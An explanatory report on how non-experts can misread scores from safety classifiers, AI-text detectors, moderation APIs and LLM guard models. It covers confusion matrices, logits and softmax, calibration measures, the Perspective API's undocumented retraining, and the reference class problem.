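# Communicating uncalibrated safety classifier scores to non-expert decision makers

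## Safety classifiers, the percentages they yield and the people who read them

A safety classifier, or detector, is a model that predicts whether an item belongs to a harmful or forbidden class. The item can be a message, an image, a student's essay or another AI model's answer. The classifier computes a number for each item. Later, a person who did not build the classifier, perhaps a head teacher, a judge or a member of parliament, reads a sentence like "the detector gave this message 87%" and has to decide what to do.

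The sentence has at least four possible meanings. The 87% may be a score for this one message. It may be the share of the message's text that the detector marked as suspect. It may be the share of messages the detector marked in a larger collection, included here by mistake. Or it may be the detector's accuracy in some test. None of these necessarily means that the message has an 87% chance of being harmful, which is how most people would read the sentence.

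### Three everyday uses

The simplest use of a safety classifier is filtering. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that reads text or images and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, among them harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. In OpenAI's example, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. A score like this, which a classifier gives one item before anyone has checked it against outcomes, is called a raw score. Software that acts on raw scores needs a threshold, and it flags as harmful any item that scores at or above it. Whether a service should then remove a flagged war film depends on that service's rules, and OpenAI advises developers against blocking content automatically based on the scores.

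Schools and publishers use detectors of AI-written text. For these detectors, the "harmful" item is a machine-written essay where the rules forbid one, and flagging it puts a person under suspicion.

In safety testing, a developer puts thousands of dangerous requests to a new model to find out how many of its answers are unsafe. Reading them all by hand is slow, so the developer often gives the job to an evaluator (also called an LLM judge), a language model that grades another model's outputs, for instance as safe or unsafe. An ordinary classifier can do part of the same work. OpenAI's moderation model can score a chatbot's answers as well as users' requests, but OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content. So if 4% of the answers in a test are flagged, some of those may be refusals.

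### What the 87% is a percentage of

Some products report a score for the whole item. GPTZero's detector of AI-written text sorts each document into one of three classes (AI, Mixed or Human) and shows the model's confidence in that class as a percentage. "100% AI" therefore means high confidence that AI wrote the whole document, and GPTZero tells users not to read it as a count of sentences.

A reader can treat such a score as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that scores match outcomes, so that 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. GPTZero claims this for its own scores in *How do I use and interpret the results from your API?*, a page for programmers, which says that a 90% verdict is right 90% of the time on similar documents. Elsewhere GPTZero concedes that perfect calibration is nearly impossible and that a score of 79% lacks context on its own. Schnell (2026), in *Who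 Wrote This?*, lists other things that "98% AI-generated" on a teacher's screen could mean, all of which would appear with the same percent sign: a rescaled model score, a rank within some reference collection, or a measure of similarity.

Unlike GPTZero, other products report the share of a document that they flag. Sheridan College's guide *Copyleaks* tells instructors that the detector's percentage "is not a confidence score". A result of 100% means that Copyleaks flagged all of the text, not that the text is certainly AI-generated. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) explains that a 30% score on a ten-page paper likely means that about three pages show the patterns of a language model. A teacher who switches between the two kinds of product but keeps reading the percentage the same way will misread it.

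Even a percentage meant as a share of the text is rougher than it looks. Copyleaks works on large sections, and if enough of a section looks machine-written, it marks the whole section, including any assignment title or institution name in it. Turnitin, whose detector many universities have built into their coursework systems, defines its figure in *How should I review the AI Writing report?* as the total amount of qualifying text (roughly, continuous prose) that likely came from a language model. But UW-Superior's guide *Canvas* tells instructors that the higher the score, the more likely it is that AI generated or manipulated the submission. It adds that the score is an average over overlapping segments, and that 50% does not mean exactly half the text. If the number is an average, 50% could come from ten segments that each score 0.5, which would make the whole essay doubtful, or from five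 segments at 1 and five at 0, which would make it look half machine-written. The University of Kansas, in *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*, also puts Turnitin's margin of error at about 15 points either way, so a 50 could be anything from 35 to 65.

A percentage can also describe a collection of texts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on the abstracts of 642 scholarly papers, with a threshold of 0.50. Of the 336 abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% (about 50) and GPTZero flagged 8.9% (about 30). The share that AI wrote could be higher or lower, because a detector can miss some AI-written abstracts and wrongly flag human ones. The percentages also can't be read as error rates, because some of the scholars may well have used AI and nobody recorded whether they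 did. To measure an error rate, the study used 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which could safely be taken as human because they predate current language models. Neither detector flagged any of those.

Readers can also easily mistake the percentage flagged in a collection for the probability that one person used AI. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of those in chemistry, but this does not mean that any particular theologian is 26.6% likely to have used AI.

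Lastly, the percentage may come from an advertisement. Workado, a company that sold a detector of AI-written text, claimed over 98 percent accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that independent testing had put the accuracy on general-purpose content at 53 percent. If half the test texts were AI-written, random guessing would get 50 percent. A figure like Workado's describes a detector's record over many texts and doesn't change with the text a customer pastes in, but readers can easily mistake it for a result for that text. One page of Pangram's guide for readers shows a result of 65% for a sample document, a separate "Confidence" in that percentage, and a claim that the product is 99.98% accurate.

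### The two-by-two table

Most of the rates experts use come from a table with four cells. In an invented example, a detector examines 1,000 messages, 10 of which are actually harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Every basic rate is one of these counts divided by one of the totals.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
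|---|---|---|
| Base rate | true share of harmful items among all examined items | 10 of 1,000, or 1% |
| Flag rate | share of all examined items that the detector flags | 108 of 1,000, or 10.8% |
| Sensitivity (also recall) | share of harmful items that it flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Miss rate | share of harmful items that it does not flag | 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Specificity | share of harmless items that it does not flag | 891 of 990, or 90% |
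| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that it flags | 99 of 990, or 10% |
| Precision (also positive predictive value) | share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 9 of 108, or about 8% |

The two rates people most often confuse are the false-positive rate and the share of flags that are wrong. In the example, the false-positive rate is 10%, yet 99 of the 108 flags, or 92%, are on harmless messages. Both rates are calculated from the same 99 mistakes, but the false-positive rate divides them by the number of harmless messages, which is much larger than the number of flags. Someone reviewing a flagged message needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. By Bayes' rule, precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector.

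Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which items are actually harmful, so a platform cannot learn either by counting its own flags. Davy makes the same point about precision and recall in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*: they need human judgement about whether each decision was right, and counts of removals or appeals cannot replace it. Sometimes an item's date can supply the correct label. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) treated application essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT as human work and calculated false-positive rates from the share that were flagged.

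The same study shows that a detector's false-positive rate depends on what counts as a flag. On whole essays, the rates for GPTZero and Pangram were low when only an "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's rate rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" and less confident verdicts were also counted. The rate also depends on the unit of text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) records that Turnitin reports a false-positive rate below 4% for sentences and below 1% for documents. At the 4% upper limit, a student who wrote every word of a 100-sentence essay could expect about four highlighted sentences, and the low rate for documents does not help if the teacher reads the highlights.

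A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The European Commission explains this trade-off to legislators in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Copyleaks presents the same choice as three "sensitivity levels". According to Sheridan College, the highest level finds subtler traces of AI but produces more false positives. The effect of changing the threshold varies. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the flag rate on recent abstracts fell only from 15.8% to 14.9%, and the miss rate on abstracts rewritten by a language model rose from 10.5% to 13.8%. Probably few of those texts had scores in the middle of the range.

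### "Accuracy"

Buyers and lawmakers see the word "accuracy" most often, but none of the seven rates above is called that. In its textbook sense, accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) uses it that way, for the percentage of articles that a detector classifies correctly. In the invented example, the detector is right about 9 harmful and 891 harmless messages, so its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. But a detector that never flagged anything would be right about all 990 harmless messages and reach 99%. When harmful items are rare, a detector that flags nothing can have higher accuracy in this sense than one that catches most of them. The Arabic study also reported the false-positive rate, since false accusation was the main concern.

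Others use "accuracy" differently. The European Commission's *Comments of the services of the Commission on some elements*, which defends a proposed law on child sexual abuse material, gives an "accuracy rate" of 88% for a tool that detects the grooming of children. It explains that the rate refers to errors among flagged messages, which makes it precision. GPTZero states an "accuracy rate" of 95% or more and gives separate error rates for its verdicts: under 2% when it is "highly confident", around 10% when "moderately confident", and 14% or higher when "uncertain". These error rates are calculated among the texts that received each verdict, so they too are closer to precision than to textbook accuracy. Pangram does not say which rate its 99.98% refers to.

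The law has not cleared this up. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, but Davy calls the information they have supplied so far essentially meaningless. With the counts in the table above, a vendor could truthfully advertise a detector as 90% accurate even though more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong. To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of.

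### Who reads the numbers, and what they must decide

In this report, a non-expert decision maker is someone who acts on a detector's score but has no means of testing the detector. Many of these people are experts in other fields.

Teachers are the best-documented case. A teacher who sees a high score must decide whether to ignore it, talk to the student or open a misconduct case. UW-Superior tells its instructors that they need not act on the score. It suggests meeting with the student before any formal step, and the document's edit history may settle the matter at that meeting. Turnitin warns in *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view* that the score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. The University of Kansas calls AI detection imperfect, stresses the instructor's own role and urges caution with Turnitin's tool. This advice is sensible,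 but it does not tell the teacher how likely it is that the student used AI, which the score seemed to show.

Teachers also set their own thresholds. GPTZero found in its research with educators that some look more closely at a score between 1 and 20%, while others wait for 50% or more. Pangram suggests that scores below 20% often reflect ordinary writing aids and that scores above 60% often warrant a conversation, though under a total ban on AI even 15% likely calls for investigation. A teacher can't apply that 15% threshold to Turnitin's scores, because Turnitin replaces every score from 1 to 19% with an asterisk to avoid false positives.

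Regulators judge whether a product performs as advertised, so they need evidence of how it performs on the kind of material customers will actually submit. The FTC alleged that Workado's model suited only academic writing, although the company marketed it for general use. Under the final order, Workado may not advertise how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim.

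Legislators decide whether a detector may, or must, run on millions of people's messages. Precision matters to them, and so does the number of false flags, because even a tiny false-positive rate produces many across billions of messages. Judges may be involved at two points. Under the European proposal on child sexual abuse material, a court or an independent administrative authority would decide whether to order a company to scan, weighing whether the order was necessary and proportionate. In an ordinary trial or a student's appeal, the judge has one flagged item and one accused person, and must decide how much weight to give the flag. A journalist who hears that a politician's speech was "87% AI" has much the same decision to make, in less time.

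Officials who read safety tests are perhaps in the most difficult position, because they may have to decide whether a model is fit for a ministry or a hospital from a line such as "unsafe answers: 2%". If a classifier did the grading, that 2% is the share of answers it flagged, which reflects both the model's failures and the classifier's mistakes. The official cannot separate the two unless someone has checked a sample of the grades by hand, including grades of "safe".

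## How a classifier produces a score between 0 and 1

A classifier turns a message into numbers, then multiplies and adds them to produce a single figure, called a logit, which can range from a large negative number to a large positive one. A final formula converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1. This makes the score look like a probability, although the classifier does not look up how often similar messages turned out to be harmful.

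### From logit to score

For a choice between two classes, such as harmful and harmless, the usual formula is the sigmoid, where z is the logit and e is about 2.718:

score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a message gets a logit, z, of 1.9. Then e⁻ᶻ is about 0.15, and the score is 1 / (1 + 0.15), or 0.87. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of −1.9 gives 0.13, and a logit of 3.8 gives 0.98. The score approaches 1 as the logit grows but never reaches it.

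With more than two classes, the model computes one logit for each class, and a formula called softmax converts them into scores that add up to 1:

score for one class = e^(logit of that class) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

With two classes, the two formulas give the same score. If "harmful" has a logit of 2.4 and "harmless" has 0.5, softmax gives 11.02 / (11.02 + 1.65), which is 0.87 again, because the score depends only on the difference between the logits, 1.9. Both formulas accept any numbers, so even logits drawn at random would produce scores between 0 and 1.

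### What training rewards

What the score means, if anything, depends on how the classifier was trained. Developers train a classifier on items that people have labelled. For each item, the training program computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the score the model gave to the correct label, and then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. For a message labelled harmful, a score of 0.87 gives a penalty of 0.14, a score of 0.98 gives 0.02, and a score of 0.13 gives about 2.

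In theory, training with this penalty should produce scores that match frequencies. If the model computes the same logit for 100 training messages, and people labelled 80 of them harmful, the total penalty for those messages is lowest when the score is 0.8. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) cites the general result that the penalty, averaged over all possible data, is lowest only when the model recovers the true probabilities.

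But a large model trained on a limited set of messages can tell nearly all of them apart. Training then fits each score to a single message's label instead of averaging over a group of 100, and the penalty for a single message is lowest at a score of 0 or 1. Once every training message is on the right side of 0.5, doubling all the logits changes no classification but still lowers the penalty on every message. In the example, the logit of 1.9 becomes 3.8 and the score rises from 0.87 to 0.98, without any new information about the message. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) likewise explains that because the penalty never reaches its minimum, training keeps pushing scores towards 0 and 1 even after the model classifies every training message correctly.

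Developers also have a reason to let this happen. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network to sort images into 100 classes, the penalty on new images rose during part of the training while the share of wrong labels on them fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who wants correct labels would keep training through that period and end up with a more accurate model whose scores are less like probabilities. Safety classifiers built on language models are similarly overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which most scores from several such models were between 90% and 100%.

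### The probability of the word "unsafe"

These newer classifiers, known as guard models, are language models trained to apply a safety policy. The prompt contains the policy and the message, and the model must answer with a fixed word such as "safe" or "unsafe". A language model computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To get a score, the software applies softmax to only the logits of the two answer words, as Liu and colleagues explain.

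Suppose a guard model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 and "safe" 0.09, with the remaining 0.31 spread over thousands of other tokens. Dropping those other tokens leaves 0.60 out of 0.69, which gives a score of 0.87. If the software picked between the two words at random according to their probabilities, it would pick "unsafe" about 87 times in 100. This frequency describes the model's next word, not the chance that the message is harmful, and would still be correct if the message were harmless.

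The score also depends on choices its readers don't see, such as which tokens to count and how to word the prompt. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a guard model that answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a risk is present. Its developers add up the probabilities of all likely tokens that contain either word, regardless of capitalisation. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small language models on sorting news items by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Moving the instruction away from the text cut the share of correct answers by 6 to 47 percentage points. These were not safety tasks, and the models had not been trained as guards, but a guard model also gets its policy through a prompt.

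A guard model can also favor one answer even without a message to classify. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a method called contextual calibration, which gives the model an empty string or "N/A", measures how it splits probability between "safe" and "unsafe", and adjusts later scores for that bias. If a model gives "unsafe" 0.70 on an empty message, a score of 0.87 on a real one is much weaker evidence than it seems.

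Developers can train a classifier to predict a frequency. *ProbGuard* (2026) took the first few tokens of a chatbot's answer, had the chatbot finish it 16 times, and trained a guard to predict the share of endings that were unsafe. If 4 of the 16 endings were unsafe, the target would be 0.25. Most guards learn from a single label instead. But the frequency applies only to that chatbot with those settings, and with 16 endings it can change only in steps of about 6 percentage points.

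### Confidence that a model states

A developer can also ask the model how sure it is. This works even with a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities. One prompt in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) asks for a whole number between 0 and 100, and another asks for a digit from 0 to 9. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten verbal labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ties each label to a range (0.7 to 0.8 for "Very good chance"), but the model has to answer with the label alone, so someone who sees only that label in a report won't know the range.

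The model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text. The stated number probably has some signal behind it, because *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) points to evidence that models compute a confidence while they generate an answer and retrieve it when asked. However, the same paper reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a language model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right when they do, but this may go too far given the evidence that models compute a confidence of their own.

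Karmakar and Chatterjee compared stated confidence with token-based confidence on the same questions. On a hard ten-option test, their five main models answered 16 to 29% of the questions correctly. The models' stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy and 25 to 60 points higher than their token-based confidence. On easier tests, the difference between the two methods was small and its direction varied. Stated confidence was therefore at its worst on the hard questions, where a reader most needs a warning. Some replies also contained no usable number. With one prompt wording, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave a readable confidence for only 0.2% of the film reviews.

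The format of the question also affects how much confidence a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model that should have been uncertain expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could decline to answer, and 80% when it had to pick a number on a scale where 5 meant certain. None of these tests involved grading safety, and most used small models, so a frontier model used as an evaluator may do better. But a confidence of "9 out of 10" in an evaluator's report could be high because the model had to give a number.

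### Ratings on a rubric

Evaluators often produce a rating instead. The developer writes a rubric that describes each grade, and the evaluator picks the grade that fits. On a scale from 1 to 5, a 1 might mean a refusal and a 5 might mean complete, usable instructions for a weapon. The grade is not a probability but a measure of how bad an answer is, assuming the evaluator judged it correctly.

According to Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer*, the Celadon classifier rates the severity of a text from 0 to 3 in each of several categories, and the software flags the text if any rating reaches 2 or the total reaches 5. It therefore flags a text with a 2 in one category and 0 elsewhere, but not a text with a 1 in three categories and 0 elsewhere, even though the second text has a higher total. Readers are unlikely to mistake a Celadon rating of 2 for a probability, but they can make that mistake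 when someone rescales ratings to fit a dashboard and 4 out of 5 becomes 0.8 or 80%. Averaging the ratings loses even more information. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model whose answers all got a 3 would have the same average as a model that refused half the requests and gave full weapon instructions for the other half.

### What providers say their numbers mean

A buyer usually can't tell which of these methods produced a score and has to rely on the provider's definition. Those definitions differ and have changed over time.

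In an earlier moderation guide, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, OpenAI described the scores as the model's confidence that a text violates its policy and warned that they "should not be interpreted as probabilities". In its current guide, OpenAI describes them as the model's confidence that the input contains content in a given category. It has replaced the warning with a notice that it plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". The old warning was more useful to a lay reader, since "confidence" with a number attached sounds like a probability to most people. Liu and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their calibration tests because such scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

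OpenAI's information sheet, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), gives a figure for each category that summarises precision over all possible thresholds, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. This figure depends only on how the scores rank the items, so it would not change if OpenAI cut every score in half. The sheet contains no measurement of calibration.

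The raw output can mislead readers in two other ways. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that the model flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. OpenAI does not return the threshold with the flag, so a reader who assumes that a flag means "more likely than not" would be wrong about that image. A score of 0 can also mean that the model did not check the category. Some categories, including harassment and hate, work only for text, so the model returns 0 for them when a user submits only an image.

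GPTZero's percentage is its confidence in one class for the whole text. It can come with yellow highlights on the sentences that most affected the result, which readers may mistake for the sentences that AI wrote. Because the model reads the text as a whole, a student who rewrites only the yellow sentences may change the score less than one who revises everything. The meaning of the percentage changed in January 2024, when GPTZero replaced a model that chose between human and AI with one that had a third class for mixed texts. The scores for all classes add up to 100%, so any share given to the new class leaves less for the other two. GPTZero warned users that the AI probability might look lower on its website than in its browser extension, which still had the old display. A teacher who compared the score of an essay from 2023 with that of one from 2024 would have been comparing percentages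 with different meanings.

Turnitin's descriptions of its AI writing indicator differ on which text the percentage covers. Turnitin (2023) introduced the indicator as an overall percentage of the document that AI tools may have generated. The company's later guides restrict it to qualifying prose, and *AI writing detection in the classic report view* adds that this is not necessarily a percentage of the entire submission. If 600 words of a 1,000-word submission qualify and Turnitin marks 240 of them, the screen shows 40%, although the marked words make up 24% of the submission.

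### The Perspective API

Perspective's toxicity score is the best-documented example of a score that people used without an agreed meaning. Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service for finding toxic comments, which other software could call through an interface known as an API. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Hartmann and colleagues also found 241 research papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 50 used it to measure the tone of online debate, 61 to evaluate language models, and 29 to filter training text for language models.

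Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The meaning of a score of 0.8 was less clear. An early page by Jigsaw's research initiative, Conversation AI, described the score as similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Later documentation, kept in copy by the makers of the software ModsysML, explained how Jigsaw labelled its training data. Between 3 and 10 paid raters judged each comment, and if 6 out of 10 called it toxic, its label was 0.6. The same documentation gave moderators a matching interpretation of scores for new comments, in which 0.9 meant that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Researchers repeated this explanation, for instance in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023).

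Others interpreted the score as the probability that a comment is toxic. Comment software from the Coral Project showed moderators a "Toxic Probability Score". Journalists at AlgorithmWatch reported that the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" had a 32% probability of being toxic, compared with 3% for the same sentence with "a French man". This comparison revealed a real bias, however the score is interpreted. But "32% probability" is hard to make sense of, because hardly anyone would leave a discussion over either sentence.

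Hartmann and colleagues reject the everyday readings of the score as a measure of how common toxic comments are, how severe a comment is, or how far raters agree. The rater shares were training labels, and the model's output for a new comment may not match the share of people who would object to it. Jigsaw also normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. A score therefore reflects the model's confidence assuming an even split, and in a forum where toxic comments are rare, a comment with the same score is less likely to be toxic.

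Perspective's score did not measure how severe a comment was. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, the documentation for a plug-in offered by the forum software Discourse, warned that the standard model would flag a friendly post that said "I love you man" with a swear word in the middle. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive word scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. They also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. An insult after that point would not have affected the score.

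Since the score had no fixed meaning, every user had to choose a threshold, and they chose different ones. The Coral Project's default was 0.8. Jigsaw suggested 0.7 or 0.9 to social scientists, and 0.9 or 0.95 to researchers who filter training data. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of language models, counted a text as toxic if it scored 0.5 or higher. A comment that scored 0.75 therefore counted as toxic in some studies but not in others, and Hartmann and colleagues note that papers often did not report the threshold.

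Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without giving users version numbers to refer to. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings and their continuations that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic openings, but the counts in its table (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%.

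Many of the new scores were clearly better. An opening about Semen Padang Football Club, an Indonesian team, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. The old model had apparently reacted to unfamiliar names and jargon. The harm came from unknowingly mixing old and new scores.

HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models, added models over several months and scored each one's output with whatever version of Perspective was running at the time. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same stored output for all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic text changed for 13 of them, and 24 positions in the ranking changed. The toxic share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. This small difference moved it up twelve places because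 the models in the middle of the ranking were so close together. The least toxic models hardly moved. An official who had used the original ranking to choose between two mid-table models could have based the choice on a difference between versions of Perspective rather than between the models.

Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. Rescoring with Perspective will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run only until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw also says it will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to give later researchers a fixed record for comparison. They acknowledge that Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors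 did, which is partly why so many of Perspective's faults are known. They also see the same dependence forming on OpenAI's free moderation service. Developers call that service under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change the model behind the name.

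## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability

Whether a score works as a probability does not depend on the formula or prompt that produced it. It depends on how often items with that score turn out to be harmful, and anyone who has enough scored items and correct labels for them can check this. A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(harmful | score = s) = s

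The left side is the probability that an item is harmful, given that its score is s.

*Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), traces the idea to weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. To judge the forecaster, one has to count how many days were wet over a long run of days with an 80% forecast. Similarly, a single message with a score of 0.87 can't prove that a classifier is calibrated or miscalibrated, even if we know whether the message is harmful.

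Calibration is useful to a decision maker because it connects scores to costs. Silva Filho and colleagues give the rule for the best threshold:

threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a school considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed case of cheating, it should act only when the probability of cheating is at least 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The school can compare a classifier's score directly with this threshold only if the score is calibrated. If only 60% of the essays scored 0.9 are machine-written, a score of 0.9 seems to justify an accusation, but the probability is actually 0.6, which is below the threshold.

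### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

Few items have the same score, so researchers sort them into ranges called bins, for example 0.8 to 0.9. A reliability diagram shows one point or bar for each bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful items on the vertical axis. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the scores in that bin are too high. A table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, which Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce, includes 15 that gave a 40 to 49% chance of rain. It rained after 8 of them (53%), so the point for that bin would lie a little above the diagonal. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many items are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal could come from a handful of items.

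The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and outcome, with each bin weighted by its number of items:

ECE = sum over all bins of (items in bin / all items) × |share harmful in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a classifier gives 100 messages a score of 0.9 and another 100 a score of 0.2, and people then check all 200.

| Score | Messages | Actually harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
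|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each bin contains half the messages, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.20. The scores are off by 20 percentage points on average, but the gap is 30 points for the high scores, which are the ones people act on. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin (here 0.30), for uses where a single bad range could do serious harm.

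The ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins. With wide bins, scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low. With narrow bins and few items, chance alone produces gaps, so small samples tend to inflate the ECE.

The Brier score doesn't require bins. It is the average squared difference between each item's classifier score and its outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), so lower is better. In the example, each of the 60 harmful messages scored 0.9 adds 0.01, and each of the 40 harmless ones adds 0.81. Each of the 10 harmful messages scored 0.2 adds 0.64, and each of the 90 harmless ones adds 0.04. The total is 43, and dividing by 200 gives 0.215. Some authors use Brier's original definition, which gives twice this number, so two published Brier scores may not be comparable.

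The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss and the refinement loss. The calibration loss is the average squared gap between score and frequency, here (0.30² + 0.10²) / 2, or 0.05. The refinement loss is the remaining 0.165, which arises because harmful and harmless messages received the same score. If the developer replaced every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.2 with 0.1, the calibration loss would fall to zero and the refinement loss would stay the same.

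Most published ECE figures for language models compare the model's confidence in its own verdict with the share of verdicts that were correct, which differs slightly from the formula above. A score of 0.1 then counts as 90% confidence in "harmless". Pooling the two verdicts can hide errors, although Silva Filho and colleagues, who call this confidence calibration, describe it as equivalent to full calibration when there are only two classes. Suppose 80 of 100 messages scored 0.9 are harmful, and none of 100 messages scored 0.1 are. The model is 90% confident in each of its 200 verdicts, and 180 of those verdicts are correct, so this version of the ECE is zero even though both scores overstate the risk by 10 percentage points.

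### What calibration does not promise

A calibrated classifier can be useless. In the example, 70 of the 200 messages are harmful, so a program that gave every message a score of 0.35 without reading it would be perfectly calibrated. Its ECE would be 0, compared with 0.20 for the real classifier, but its scores would not help anyone choose which messages to look at. The Brier score does reflect this weakness, and is slightly better (lower) for the miscalibrated classifier, at 0.215, than for the program, at 0.2275. A low ECE alone therefore does not show that a vendor's product can distinguish harmful items from harmless ones.

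Calibration also doesn't determine the probability for one person. Suppose reviewers have checked 400 messages and sorted them by where users posted them and whether the messages contain the word "kill".

| | Contains "kill" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming forum | 10 of 100 harmful | 0 of 100 harmful |
| Other forums | 70 of 100 harmful | 20 of 100 harmful |

One classifier uses only whether a message contains "kill". It gives messages with the word a score of 0.40 (80 of 200) and all others 0.10 (20 of 200). A second classifier uses only the forum, and gives messages from the gaming forum 0.05 (10 of 200) and all others 0.45 (90 of 200). Both are perfectly calibrated, but a message containing "kill" on the gaming forum gets 0.40 from the first and 0.05 from the second. A third classifier that used both facts would give it 0.10 and would also be calibrated.

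Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A case belongs to many groups, each group has its own frequency, and the probability depends on which group one picks. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. There is plenty of mortality data, but the answer depends on which of Sam's characteristics an insurer uses to choose the people to compare him with. Using all of them doesn't help, because then the group contains only Sam. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that one can learn averages over large enough groups from data, but not the probability for an individual.

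Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including those that treat probability as a frequency or as a degree of belief. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) disagrees that it is a problem, because it treats probabilities as predictions that depend on how someone has described the case. Either way, a judge who hears "40%" needs to know which facts about the message went into the number.

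The same difficulty affects the claim that a score is calibrated. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that unless prediction is perfect, each person belongs to some groups for which the scores are calibrated and others for which they are not. The first classifier's score of 0.40 is correct across all messages with "kill", but the true share is 10% in the gaming forum and 70% elsewhere. A student who says a detector is less reliable for people like her may be right even if the detector passed its calibration test.

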